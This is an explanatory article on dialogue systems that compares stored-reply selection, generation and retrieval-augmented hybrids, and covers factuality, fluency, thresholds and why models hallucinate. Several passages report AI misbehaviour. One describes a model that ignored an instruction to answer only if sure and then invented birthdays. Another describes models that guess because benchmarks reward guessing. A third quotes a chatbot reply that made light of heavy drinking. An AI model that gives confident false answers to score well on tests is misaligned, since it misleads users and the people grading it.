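# Factual Reliability and Fluency in Dialogue Systems That Combine Retrieval and Generation

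## Two ways to produce a reply, and the two qualities in tension

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language, by text or speech. Shops, banks and airlines use such programs to answer customers, and general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have made them familiar to many more people. *A Survey on Dialogue Systems* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) divides the field by purpose. Task-oriented systems help users do things such as book a table, while non-task-oriented systems, or chatbots, converse on open topics. The two purposes overlap in practice. The survey cites one count in which nearly 80% of messages in online shopping were chit-chat.

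A dialogue system can pick a reply that somebody wrote earlier or compose a new one. Picking is the older method. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, looked for key words in the user's message and returned a response prepared for those words. Composing became a serious alternative in the 2010s, when researchers began to train neural networks on large collections of conversations.

### Selecting, generating and combining

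Suppose a shop's policy reads "Opened headphones may be returned within 14 days" and allows 30 days for unopened ones. A customer asks "Can I return headphones?" and, after an answer, "What if I've opened them?" The second question makes no sense on its own because it doesn't mention headphones or returns. To answer it, a system needs the conversation history, which is the messages both sides have sent so far.

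A retrieval-based system holds a fixed collection of complete replies written in advance. It scores them against the question and the conversation history and sends the best match. Here it might send "Opened headphones may be returned within 14 days", exactly as the shop's staff wrote it. That is correct but a little stiff; a shop assistant would probably have started with "Yes, you still can". The system can also send this reply only if somebody has written it. If the collection covers only unopened headphones, the customer may receive the 30-day rule for those, which is fluent but wrong for an opened pair.

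A generative system writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using a language model that assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far. Without the shop's policy, such a system might write "Yes, you can usually still return opened headphones within 30 days, as long as they're undamaged." This follows naturally from the customer's question, but the 30 days reflect typical return policies in the training text and are wrong for this shop. A more cautious model might reply that the period depends on the shop, which is true but doesn't help the customer much.

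A hybrid system uses both retrieved text and a generative model. It might find the policy, add it to the language model's input, and produce "Yes, you can still return them, but you have 14 days instead of 30." The policy text is a passage, meaning a piece of a document that serves as evidence and was not written as a reply. Generating a reply from retrieved passages is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Other hybrids rank stored and generated replies against each other, including the one in *A Hybrid Retrieval-Generation Neural Conversation Model* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2019).

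Huang, Zhu and Gao (2020), in *Challenges in Building Intelligent Open-domain Dialog Systems*, cover all these designs with one formula:

Ŷ = arg max P(Y | X, C), over all Y in Ω

X is the user's latest message, C is the context (here, the conversation history), Ω is the set of candidate replies, and P is a learned score. The system looks for the candidate with the highest score. If C is empty, the system treats every message as the first and cannot answer a follow-up such as "What if I've opened them?"

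The designs differ most in Ω, the set of candidate replies. In a retrieval-based system, Ω is a list of replies fetched from the collection, while in a generative system it is every possible sequence of tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens. A manager can read 500 stored replies and delete the wrong ones, but nobody can do that for 10^47. Generation is still appealing because a set that large contains a good answer to almost any question a customer could ask.

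### True, faithful and attributable

The usual terms for reliability describe different ways a reply about the return period can go wrong. Factuality means that what the reply says is true. Faithfulness means that the passages given to the system support what the reply says, whether or not it is true. Attribution means that a reader can trace a claim to an identified source that supports it.

A reply can be faithful to its source and still be untrue. Suppose a shop cut the return period for opened headphones to 7 days last month, but its policy page still lists 14 days. A hybrid system that retrieves the page and tells a customer 14 days has given a faithful but false reply, which is also attributable if it links to the page. If the model had departed from the page and written "7 days", the reply would have been true but unfaithful. A more faithful model would still give the wrong answer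 until someone corrected the page.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines attribution as a test. The system must supply an identified source P along with its statement s, and an ordinary hearer must be willing to affirm "According to P, s". A statement supported by the outdated page passes. This is by design, since the test does not judge factuality and leaves the quality of the source to other measures.

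In conversation, the meaning of a reply can depend on earlier turns. In their example, a system answers a question about George Harrison's age with "he was 25 years old". A reader can check this only after using the conversation history to expand it to "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". The expanded version is called an explicature, and it is what the hearer judges. Similarly, the policy supports "Yes, within 30 days" as an answer about unopened headphones, but not as an answer to "What if I've opened them?"

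Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, give formal versions of faithfulness and factual correctness. They treat an answer as a set of claims c and compare it with a reference text R:

- The answer fails on faithfulness if R does not support some claim c.
- The answer fails on factual correctness if R contradicts some claim c, or if some c is a specific, checkable claim and is untrue.

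The two criteria give different results when a correct answer includes a true detail that R lacks. If the system correctly adds that the returns desk closes at six, the reply is correct but not faithful. Valjakka and colleagues compared automatic and human labels on 900 question–answer pairs and found that automatic labelers may judge faithfulness when the benchmark is meant to measure correctness. Their definition of correctness assumes that the reference is sound, which is reasonable for the quiz-style questions they studied but riskier for a shop's website. The true answer "7 days" would fail both criteria because it contradicts the outdated page.

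The popular term "hallucination" can mean either a plausible statement that is false or one that the source does not support, so a hallucination rate means little without its definition. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) defines hallucination relative to the source document. Intrinsic hallucinations distort what the document contains, and extrinsic ones add something that a reader could not infer from it. An extrinsic addition can be true, but over 90% of those produced by the models in that 2020 study were wrong. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, applies the word to conflicts with world knowledge as well as to departures from a source. *HalluLens* (2025) restricts it to output inconsistent with the user's input or the training data. Under that definition, an outdated answer about the latest Summer Olympics can be non-factual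 without being a hallucination if it matches the training data.

### What "fluency" covers

Fluency also has more than one sense. In the narrow sense, it means correct grammar and natural wording, which is how *Sketch-Fill-A-R* (2019), a study of chatbots with assigned personas, defined it for its raters. A stored reply is nearly always fluent in this sense because a person wrote it.

A grammatical sentence may still not fit the conversation. The 14-day sentence is a sound answer to "What if I've opened them?" but a useless one to "Do you sell headphones?" For this reason, *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021) recommends that raters score readability, relevance and naturalness separately. A reply must also agree with what the system has already said. Huang and colleagues show a chatbot that answered "I am a boy" and, one question later, "Yes, I am a girl", which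 are each fine alone but contradict each other. Fluency in the fuller sense therefore means natural, well-formed language that fits the conversation.

Engagingness, or whether a person wants to carry on talking, should be treated separately from both factual reliability and fluency. For *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019), crowdworkers chatted with 28 versions of a chatbot and rated each on eight aspects, including fluency, making sense and engagingness. When the researchers pushed the chatbot towards rarer, more specific words, its ratings for engagingness rose but those for fluency and sense fell. Engagingness peaked when about 66% of the chatbot's messages contained a question, compared with 29% in the human conversations. In *Sketch-Fill-A-R*, ratings of fluency and engagingness correlated at only 0.46, even though the paper's definition of engagingness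 included fit with the conversation.

More recent work shows the same separation. *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue* (2024) notes that an earlier study of the trade-off equated fluency with sensibleness, and reports separate ratings for sensibleness and interestingness. Two of its systems, T5 and Dodeca, scored almost the same on sensibleness (0.842 and 0.846) but differed more on interestingness (0.697 and 0.738). How much engagingness matters depends on the job. Somebody with a 14-day deadline wants an answer and may not want to continue the conversation.

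### How the contrast has changed

Chen and colleagues summed up the choice in 2017 in a phrase that still fits many people's picture of it. Retrieval-based systems often gave "precise but blunt" answers, and generative systems tended to give "fluent but meaningless" ones. By meaningless they had in mind replies such as "I don't know", which suit almost any message and are common in the conversations that the models learned from. Elsewhere, though, the same survey credits retrieval with "informative and fluent responses". Two years later Yang and colleagues drew up a fuller comparison, and in it fluency went to retrieval:

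| Property | Retrieval-based | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Natural, because people wrote the replies | Sometimes poor, with grammatical errors |
| Flexibility | Set of replies fixed in advance | Can produce new replies |
| Unfamiliar context | Hard to handle | Generalizes easily |
| Variety | Usually good if the collection is varied | Tends towards bland replies |
| Factual content | Easy to retrieve | Hard to bring in from outside |
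| Control | Easy to control and explain | Hard to control |

Most of the apparent conflict over fluency probably arises because the word can mean different things. Stored replies had better grammar, while generated replies could respond to contexts that the collection had never covered. Both the phrase and the table are researchers' summaries of the systems of their day, not measurements. The generative systems were mainly sequence-to-sequence models, which encode the user's message as numbers and then produce a reply word by word.

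Large language models, trained on far more text, have since removed most of the grammatical weakness. In *Soda-Eval*, Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024) read 100 dialogues generated by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, and compared the faults they found with an earlier analysis of chatbots from before 2022. Problems of fluency, in the narrow sense, were at about 0%, against 1% for the older chatbots, so grammar had largely stopped being a problem even in the older group. The big change was in relevance, with irrelevant replies falling from 48% to about 0%. Incoherence, mostly contradictions of something said earlier, hardly changed (14% against 15%). The comparison somewhat favors GPT-3.5, because the model wrote both sides of each dialogue and never had to follow a real person's change of subject.

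Factual errors have lasted longer. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025), in *MEDAL*, generated conversations in six languages between eight openly available chatbots and simulated users, and had GPT-4.1 label the faults in nearly 36,000 of them. False statements were the fault that even the stronger chatbots had some difficulty avoiding, and the best of them made one in 2.7% of its dialogues. Some models also still made language errors, such as the Qwen family, which included Chinese or English words in some German replies.

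Current models are much better on facts, but unevenly so. When the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched a set of difficult factual questions, the best models scored barely above zero on an index where zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which drops questions that had become too easy, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the best recall, with 68% of answers correct, but a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description suggests, that model answers about 22 questions in 100 incorrectly. When Gemini 4 Argon fails to answer a question correctly, it gives a wrong answer only 4% of the time and otherwise gives a partial answer or none. Because the questions are deliberately hard, these figures do not predict error rates in ordinary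 conversation. Some familiar errors have nearly disappeared. Vladimir Gubailovsky (2026), in the Russian magazine *TechInsider*, reports a Stanford re-test in which the newest models almost never invented references.

Better recall does little to help with the headphones, however, because the shop's return policy may never have appeared in any training text, or may have changed since. A system has to get the policy from an outside source. This is the argument for hybrids, and it raises two questions.

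One question is whether a reply can be more reliable without being less fluent. The safest reply is extractive, meaning that it copies the policy sentence word for word. "Yes, but you have 14 days instead of 30" is abstractive, meaning that it rewords and combines its source. It reads better, but rewording can introduce errors. The other question is whether hybrids make fewer false statements than generative systems. Including the policy in the model's input should help, but the system may retrieve the rule for unopened headphones, the page may be out of date, or the model may write "30 days" even when its input contains the right sentence.

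## How a system selects a stored reply, and why that is dependable but rigid

A retrieval-based system needs a collection of replies to choose from. People can write the replies for the system, or a program can gather them from past conversations. Lowe, Pow and colleagues (2015), in *The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus*, gathered theirs from eleven years of public chat rooms where volunteers helped users of Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. Their program separated the chat logs into nearly a million two-person conversations containing about 7 million messages. Yoon and Park (2026), in *Staged Linguistic Seeding*, describe a much smaller collection for the contact centers of a car business and a consumer electronics business. It has 319 entries, each consisting of an identifier, a typical question and an answer that a person has checked.

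### Fetching candidates

When a message arrives, the system first makes a shortlist. The older way is to look for shared words and give rare words more weight. A standard weighting, which Lowe and colleagues used as their baseline, is TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency):

tfidf(w, d) = f(w, d) × log(N / n)

Here f(w, d) is the number of times the word w occurs in the text d, N is the number of texts in the collection, and n is the number of texts that contain w. Suppose the shop has 500 stored replies, of which 50 mention returns, 10 mention headphones and 5 mention opened goods. The weights are about 2.3 for "return", 3.9 for "headphones" and 4.6 for "opened". The system turns each text into a vector of these weights and ranks the replies by how close their vectors are in direction to the customer's.

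If the system joins the customer's two questions, the combined text contains all three words. The 14-day reply does too, if "return" and "returned" count as the same word. The 30-day reply ranks lower because it has "unopened" instead of "opened". But if the system searches with only "What if I've opened them?", the only word that matches the collection is "opened", which gives little basis for ranking the reply about headphones above one about opened software.

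Word overlap also fails when customers use different words from the question on file. In Yoon and Park's car data, one request for the showroom's address was "how do I set my GPS to get there?", which shares no content word with the question on file, "where is the showroom?". Of their test questions about cars, 49% had no content word in common with the matching question on file.

Vector similarity is meant to close this gap. A neural network converts each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and is trained to give similar vectors to texts that belong together. The vector for "What if I've taken them out of the box?" can then be close to the vector for the 14-day reply, even though the two texts share no words. The system can compare the customer's message with the stored replies or, as Huang and colleagues describe, with the earlier messages that those replies answered.

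### Scoring each candidate against the conversation

Humeau, Shuster and colleagues (2019), in *Poly-encoders*, compared three ways of scoring a reply. The simplest, the bi-encoder, has one network for the conversation and another for the reply. Each produces a single vector, and the score is their dot product:

s(context, reply) = y_context · y_reply

A dot product is calculated by multiplying the matching numbers in two vectors and adding the results. If the conversation's vector were (2, 1), the 14-day reply's (3, 1) and the 30-day reply's (3, −1), the scores would be 2×3 + 1×1 = 7 and 2×3 − 1×1 = 5, so the system would select the 14-day reply. The real vectors had 768 numbers, none with an easily readable meaning. Since a reply's vector doesn't depend on the conversation, the system can compute all the reply vectors in advance. The drawback is that the network has to compress the whole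 conversation into one vector before comparing it with any reply.

A cross-encoder avoids that compression. It joins the conversation and one candidate reply into a single text and runs both through the same network, so that every word of the reply can interact with every word of the conversation. A final layer, W, turns the result into a score:

s(context, reply) = y_(context, reply) W

This should help with a pair like "opened" and "unopened", where one word determines which reply is right. It is also very slow, because the system cannot compute anything in advance and must run the full network for every candidate.

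The poly-encoder is a compromise. It keeps one precomputed vector per reply but represents the conversation with m vectors, where m was 16, 64 or 360 in the experiments. Each reply then gets its own weighted mixture of those vectors:

y_context = Σ wᵢ yᵢ, with (w₁, …, wₘ) = softmax(y_reply · y₁, …, y_reply · yₘ)

The softmax turns the m dot products into positive weights that sum to 1, so the parts of the conversation most relevant to a reply count most towards its score. The score is a dot product, as in the bi-encoder.

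The benchmarks worked like a multiple-choice test. The system saw a conversation and had to pick the message that a person really sent next from a list padded with wrong ones. ConvAI2 consists of small talk between people playing assigned characters, and the other two consist of Ubuntu support chats. These are the results from 2019, with all three designs pre-trained on Reddit conversations:

| Design | ConvAI2, 1 in 20 | DSTC7, 1 in 100 | Ubuntu V2, 1 in 10 | Time to score 100,000 replies |
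|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-encoder | 84.8% | 70.9% | 83.6% | 22 ms |
| Poly-encoder (m = 360) | 86.8% | 71.4% | 85.9% | 88 ms |
| Cross-encoder | 87.9% | 71.7% | 86.5% | about 266 s (estimated) |

These times are for a graphics processor. Four and a half minutes is too slow for a live conversation, but a system can use a faster method to fetch a shortlist and run the cross-encoder only on that. At the measured speed of 2.6 seconds for 1,000 replies, scoring the best 20 would take about a twentieth of a second.

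Pre-training data mattered about as much as model design. A bi-encoder pre-trained on Reddit scored 84.8% on ConvAI2, the same as a cross-encoder pre-trained on books and Wikipedia.

### What the benchmarks left out

Selection improved quickly between 2015 and 2019. In 2015, Lowe and colleagues' TF-IDF baseline picked the right message from ten candidates 41.0% of the time, and their best neural network managed 60.4%. Guessing would give 10%. The 2019 figure of 86.5% comes from a revised version of the dataset, so the comparison is only rough.

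These scores are a weaker guide to how a shop's assistant would perform than they seem. Boussaha, Hernandez and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Retrieval-Based Dialogue Systems*, objected that most benchmarks offered only ten candidates, when a working system has to search far more, and that the wrong candidates were sampled at random. Random replies are often easy to reject. In one of Lowe and colleagues' examples, somebody asks about moving hard drives and the wrong candidate explains how to stop a running program. The shop's selector has the much harder task of telling a 14-day rule from a 30-day rule about the same headphones. The benchmarks also don't measure truth, since the "right" reply is whatever the volunteer typed next.

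Test questions can also leak into the collection. Yoon and Park searched for the entries that answered 6,000 questions from their operational logs. Word-overlap search ranked the right entry first 86% of the time when the index included those same questions, but 10% when it held only the answers. They therefore used phrasings kept out of the index for their main results.

### Why stored replies are dependable

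The main advantage of a stored reply is that someone can check it before any user sees it. Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching the last mile?*, examined this advantage under European law for a chatbot that supports stroke survivors. If the chatbot follows decision trees that lead to fixed replies, clinicians can review and validate every reply in advance, and the manufacturer can document them all. This matters if the chatbot counts as a medical device, because the manufacturer must then demonstrate that it is safe. The team knew of no purely generative chatbot certified as a medical device, though one that retrieves from a controlled database is certified.

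A chatbot built only from if-then rules also falls outside the EU's AI Act, but the Act covers chatbots that use any machine learning. The manufacturer would therefore lose the exemption by using a bi-encoder, even if every reply stayed the same.

Fixed wording also makes mistakes easier to trace. If the log records just an entry's identifier, staff can find exactly what the customer read and correct the entry once for everyone.

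Yoon and Park put the argument into a formula. Let ρ be the share of questions for which the system picks the wrong entry. If it copies the entry word for word, its error rate is ρ and it never adds an unsupported claim. If a model writes the reply from the entries instead, the rate of unsupported replies is

(1 − ρ)η + ρη′

where η is the rate when the evidence is right and η′ the rate when it is wrong. To estimate η, they gave two small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 the same retrieved entries and had a third model, GPT-4o, judge the results. On the 136 questions where retrieval had succeeded, the judge found unsupported content in 7.4% of GPT-4o mini's replies and 13.2% of GPT-4.1 mini's. It flagged one copied reply (0.7%), which must have been the judge's own mistake. Copying did not make the replies much more complete, however. By the judge's reckoning 81.6% of the copied replies covered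 the expected answer, against 74.3% and 80.9% for the two models.

The formula assumes that the entries are true, but a reply copied from a forum is only as accurate as the original post. One of the sample conversations that Lowe and colleagues extracted opens with "Haha sucker", and a selector could in principle send that line to a customer. The technical advice in those logs dates from 2004 to 2015, so much of it must be obsolete by now. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) lists outdated and inaccurate answers among the faults of a system that drew on the question-and-answer site AskUbuntu and similar forums.

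Vetted replies can go out of date as well, like the 14-day rule after the shop cut the period to 7 days.

### Coverage, selection and the threshold

Even a collection of true replies can only answer the questions that it covers. Suppose it holds a right reply for 80% of customers' questions, and the selector finds that reply 90% of the time when it exists. The share of questions answered correctly is then

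0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72

Out of 100 questions, 72 get the right reply. For another 8, the right reply is stored but the selector misses it, and for the remaining 20, no right reply is stored. A perfect selector would raise the total only to 80. If one in twenty of the right replies goes out of date, coverage falls from 80% to 76% and correct answers fall from 72% to about 68%.

What happens to the other 28 questions depends on the threshold. A system that always returns its highest-scoring candidate sends a wrong reply to all 28. A system with a threshold declines when the best score is too low, or when the best two are too close together, and can then ask the customer to clarify or call in a human. Scores don't separate right from wrong perfectly, so the threshold also blocks some correct replies. With invented but plausible figures, the trade might look like this:

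| Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 28 | 0 | 72% |
| Moderate | 66 | 8 | 26 | 89% |
| Strict | 50 | 2 | 48 | 96% |

A shop would probably choose the moderate setting, while a hospital might prefer the strict one and hire more staff to handle the questions the system declines.

Yoon and Park found a harsher trade-off between coverage and accuracy in their logs. Their index held only answers, so the right entry ranked first just 13% of the time. When the system answered only the tenth of answerable questions it was most confident about, 65% of its replies were right, but this fell to 24% when it answered half of the answerable questions. If a wrong answer was counted as 20 times as bad as a clarifying question, the best policy was to answer fewer than 1% of questions automatically.

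Actual coverage can be well below 80%. By Yoon and Park's rule-based labels, the system should not have directly answered 59% of the 6,000 logged questions, mostly because it first needed to ask what the caller meant. *A Systematic Review on the Potential of AI and ChatGPT* (2024) reports that Rosie, a question-answering chatbot for mothers, left 48 of 185 messages unanswered.

Selection depends heavily on how many phrasings of each question the system has stored. With one typical question per entry, Yoon and Park's best search method found the right entry for 61% of test questions about electronics and 59% of those about cars. They then had a person describe the different ways of asking each question, and a language model turn the descriptions into thousands of variants. This raised the figures to 88% and 93%. The test questions came from the same descriptions, which probably inflated these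 figures. On car questions that a model had written without the descriptions, the figure was 65%. *The Brain That Goes Quiet* (2026), a small experiment on one laptop, reported the same problem. Its system chose correctly for 92.8% of questions phrased in the documents' vocabulary but did worse on colloquial ones.

### Where fixed replies fall short

A selector can send only replies that somebody has written, so it can't combine two of them. If one reply covers opened headphones and another covers gifts, neither fully answers a customer who has opened headphones they received as a gift. Staff can write a reply for each combination, but a shop with 40 kinds of product, each opened or unopened and each a gift or not, would need 160 replies. Distinguishing online from store purchases would double that to 320. Each new reply needs vetting and adds another near-identical candidate that the selector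 could pick by mistake. Razumovskaia, Glavaš and colleagues (2021), in *Crossing the Conversational Chasm*, note that the quality of selected replies depends heavily on the size of the collection.

Follow-up questions are difficult for a related reason. Some of the selectors that Boussaha and colleagues reviewed treat the whole conversation as one long message. Others compare each candidate with every earlier message separately and then combine the scores, which makes it easier to connect "them" with "headphones". But better matching only helps the system find a stored reply. Answering a customer who asks "So is it too late for the pair I bought on the 3rd?" requires counting the days since the purchase, which no stored reply can do.

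The most misleading failure is a true reply to the wrong question, such as quoting the 30-day rule to a customer with an opened pair. The stakes are higher in medicine. *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant in India that answers high-risk messages with templates written by experts and lets a model answer the rest. On a test set of 150 messages, its triage step caught 86.7% of emergencies. For the emergencies it missed, the system did not use the expert's template, although one existed.

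Scripted conversation can also feel mechanical. *Neural Conversational Agent for Weight Loss Counseling* describes scripted health chatbots as laborious to build and prone to impersonal or repetitive replies. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) report a randomized trial of Woebot, a mental-health chatbot, conducted in late 2023. For two weeks, 79 adults used a scripted version and 81 used one with generative elements. Users confirmed that the scripted version had understood their problem 69% of the time, compared with 98% for the generative one. Yet satisfaction was almost the same (24.0 and 23.5 points), so being misunderstood seems to have bothered people less than one might expect. The trial was too small for firm comparisons, and Woebot's maker ran it.

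Reviewers found no breach of the safety rules in 2,207 generated replies. But one reply told a hungover user that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories", which a clinician would probably not have approved for a set of stored replies. The company discontinued the Woebot app in 2025. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* attributes this to regulatory uncertainty and a growing preference for generative systems, and notes that the commercial version appears to have relied on scripts to the end.

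## How a model generates a reply, and why that is fluent but inconsistent

A generative system can answer the customer who received opened headphones as a gift, because it doesn't need a stored reply for that combination. Its language model, a neural network, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats until it picks one that marks the end of the reply.

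### From token probabilities to a reply

Multiplying the probabilities from all the steps gives the probability of the whole reply:

P(Y | X, C) = P(y₁ | X, C) × P(y₂ | y₁, X, C) × … × P(yₘ | y₁, …, yₘ₋₁, X, C)

Here X is again the latest message, C is the conversation history, and y₁ to yₘ are the tokens of the reply Y. Each token depends on all the earlier ones, which keeps the text coherent in grammar and topic. This dependence also makes early mistakes hard to undo, because once "30" is in the reply, the most likely continuations are those that fit it.

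Developers train the network to predict the next token in a very large body of text. They adjust it to reduce a loss, which for one reply is

L = −Σ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, X, C)

The loss is low when the network assigns a high probability to the tokens a person wrote, whether or not the text is true.

Suppose the training text includes the return rules of 100 shops for opened headphones. Sixty shops allow 30 days, 25 allow 14 days and 15 allow some other period. The average loss on the number is lowest, at about 0.94 with natural logarithms, when the model's probabilities match those shares (0.60, 0.25 and 0.15). A model that put 0.98 on "30" and 0.01 on each alternative would have a loss of about 1.85. Training therefore discourages certainty that the data don't justify. But "14" and "30" both remain probable, and the loss doesn't measure which of them is correct for this customer's shop.

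The customer's answer then depends on how the system picks a token. If it always takes the most probable one, it always writes "30", which is wrong here. If it samples according to the probabilities, it writes "14" a quarter of the time, and two customers who ask the same question get different answers more than half the time (1 − 0.60² − 0.25² − 0.15² ≈ 0.56).

Developers can control the randomness with a setting called temperature, T. The system raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At T = 0.5, the three probabilities become about 0.81, 0.14 and 0.05. The answers are more consistent, but the system gives the correct one less often. Lowering the temperature helps only when the most probable answer is right, unless the decoding rule also favors the wording of a source.

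### Generic replies

The sequence-to-sequence models of the mid-2010s often produced replies that were too vague to be wrong. Their more specific replies could be inconsistent. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that answered "I come from Shanghai" with "Cool! I am from Beijing, we come from the same city!"

Training on likelihood helps explain the vagueness. A specific question has many possible answers, each with many wordings, so no single wording gets much probability. "I don't know" suits most questions and has few variants, so it can be the most probable reply even if people usually give a more specific answer.

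Li, Galley and colleagues (2016), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, proposed choosing the reply with a different score:

log p(reply given context) − λ log p(reply)

The second term penalizes replies that are common whatever the context, and λ sets the size of the penalty. When λ is 1, the score is the pointwise mutual information between the context and the reply, which measures how much more likely the context makes that reply. These invented figures show the effect:

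| Reply | log p(reply given context) | log p(reply) | Score with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | −4.6 | −4.8 | −2.2 |
| "You have 14 days if they're opened." | −6.2 | −11.5 | −0.5 |

"I don't know" is the more likely reply, but penalizing common replies makes the specific one score higher. Ungrammatical sentences are also rare, so the penalty can favor them too. Li, Galley and colleagues addressed this by penalizing only the first few words, which largely determine the rest of the reply. They also tried generating a list of candidates and reranking them by how well each one predicted the context. Neither method makes a reply more truthful, since the false reply "You have 30 days if they're opened" would score about as well.

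Bland replies like these were mostly a problem with the small models of that period. Large models rarely need this remedy, and when one does answer "I don't know", that may be the best reply available.

### Where false statements come from

Part of the problem comes from the conversations that models learn from. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) examined datasets in which people had chatted with a passage of text in front of them. More than 60% of the human replies in the standard benchmarks were not supported by the passages. Much of the unsupported material was opinion and personal experience, which is normal in conversation and often true. But models trained on these replies learned to add even more unsupported material than the people had. A shop whose staff often answer from memory could cause the same problem by training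 a model on its chat logs.

Other errors come from limits of the model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked in ten trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3. The model handles words as tokens of several letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

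Errors about rare facts are harder to fix, because more reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Random sampling explains why the dates differed, but not why the model gave a date despite the instruction.

Research on how models work internally offers a partial explanation. In 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that Claude has circuits that make it decline questions by default, and that information about a familiar subject suppresses them. If the model recognizes a name but has little information about the person, the name can still suppress these circuits, and the model invents an answer.

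### The statistical argument

Kalai and colleagues argue that some false statements follow from the way models learn, even if every training text is true. They compare generating a statement with the easier task of judging one. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements drawn from the training distribution and half are false statements chosen at random. Any language model can take this test if it accepts each statement whose probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. They prove that

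err ≥ 2 × err_test − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's own output that is false, err_test is its error rate on the test, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is a measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the probability that they have in the training distribution.

The proof considers the two mistakes that the model can make on the test:

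- It can accept a false statement. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but an accepted one has a probability above 1/|E| in the model's output. It therefore appears there more than twice as often as in the test.
- It can reject a true statement. If the model is well calibrated, its rejected statements have about the same total probability in its output as in the training data. The true ones among them can account for at most |V|/|E| of that, so the rest must be false.

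Each birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. A well-calibrated model that gets 10% of the test wrong must therefore give false answers to at least 19% of birthday questions.

The model fails the test more often when the facts are rarer. Kalai and colleagues measure rarity with the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. In their example, if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model (one that has had only the initial next-token training) should give false answers on at least 20% of birthday facts. The full theorem subtracts small corrections, which come to about two percentage points with 100 million training examples and perfect calibration.

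The idea of estimating how much is missing from how much appears only once goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, then about a fifth of future sightings will probably be of new species. Similarly, if many facts appear only once in the training data, many others probably don't appear at all, and a small shop's return policy could easily be one of them.

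Kalai and Vempala had already derived a bound of this kind in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The 2025 version adds users' questions and the option of answering "I don't know".

### Assumptions and objections

The assumptions that the training data contain no errors and that each fact has only one wording make the bound conservative. Real data are messier, which should produce more false statements.

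The assumption that facts are arbitrary is more open to question. Return periods follow a useful pattern, unlike birthdays. If shops only ever allowed 14, 30, 60 or 90 days, there would be three wrong answers and two valid ones, so |V|/|E| would be 0.67. The general inequality would then not guarantee any errors unless the model failed more than a third of the test. A model can also guess a return period correctly far more often than a birthday.

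More importantly, the theorem applies only to calibrated models. Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no false statements if its database is correct. Such a program is close to a retrieval-based system with a strict threshold. Training after the base stage can also change a model's calibration, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-4. The theorem is therefore a good explanation of why models start out making false statements, but it doesn't show that they must continue to do so.

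Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess when unsure because of how they are graded. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that is 10% sure of an answer gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one might give partial credit.

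They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If t = 0.9, the deduction is 9 points, so answering "30 days" with 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points, and the model should abstain. The level t serves the same purpose as the threshold in a retrieval-based system.

The incentive is real, but the paper doesn't measure how many false statements it causes. The paper relies on a review of benchmarks and reports no experiment in which a model trained under the new grading made fewer errors. Some newer tests, including the Artificial Analysis index of factual questions, deduct points for wrong answers. Retrieval often reduces hallucination, but ordinary grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

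### Contradictions between turns

A reply can also conflict with what the system said earlier. A basic generative system keeps no record of what it has told the customer beyond the text of the conversation, and it samples each new reply from the model's probabilities given that text. Early chatbots made poor use of that text. They had also learned from thousands of people who gave different answers to questions about their age, home or sex, which helps to explain the chatbot that claimed to be a boy and then a girl.

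Huang and colleagues distinguish consistency of persona, style and context. A chatbot with a consistent persona keeps to the character its developers gave it, and they can make the persona more consistent by describing that character in the model's input. A chatbot with consistent context does not contradict the conversation so far. Such contradictions are harder to prevent, because the system can't predict which earlier statement will matter.

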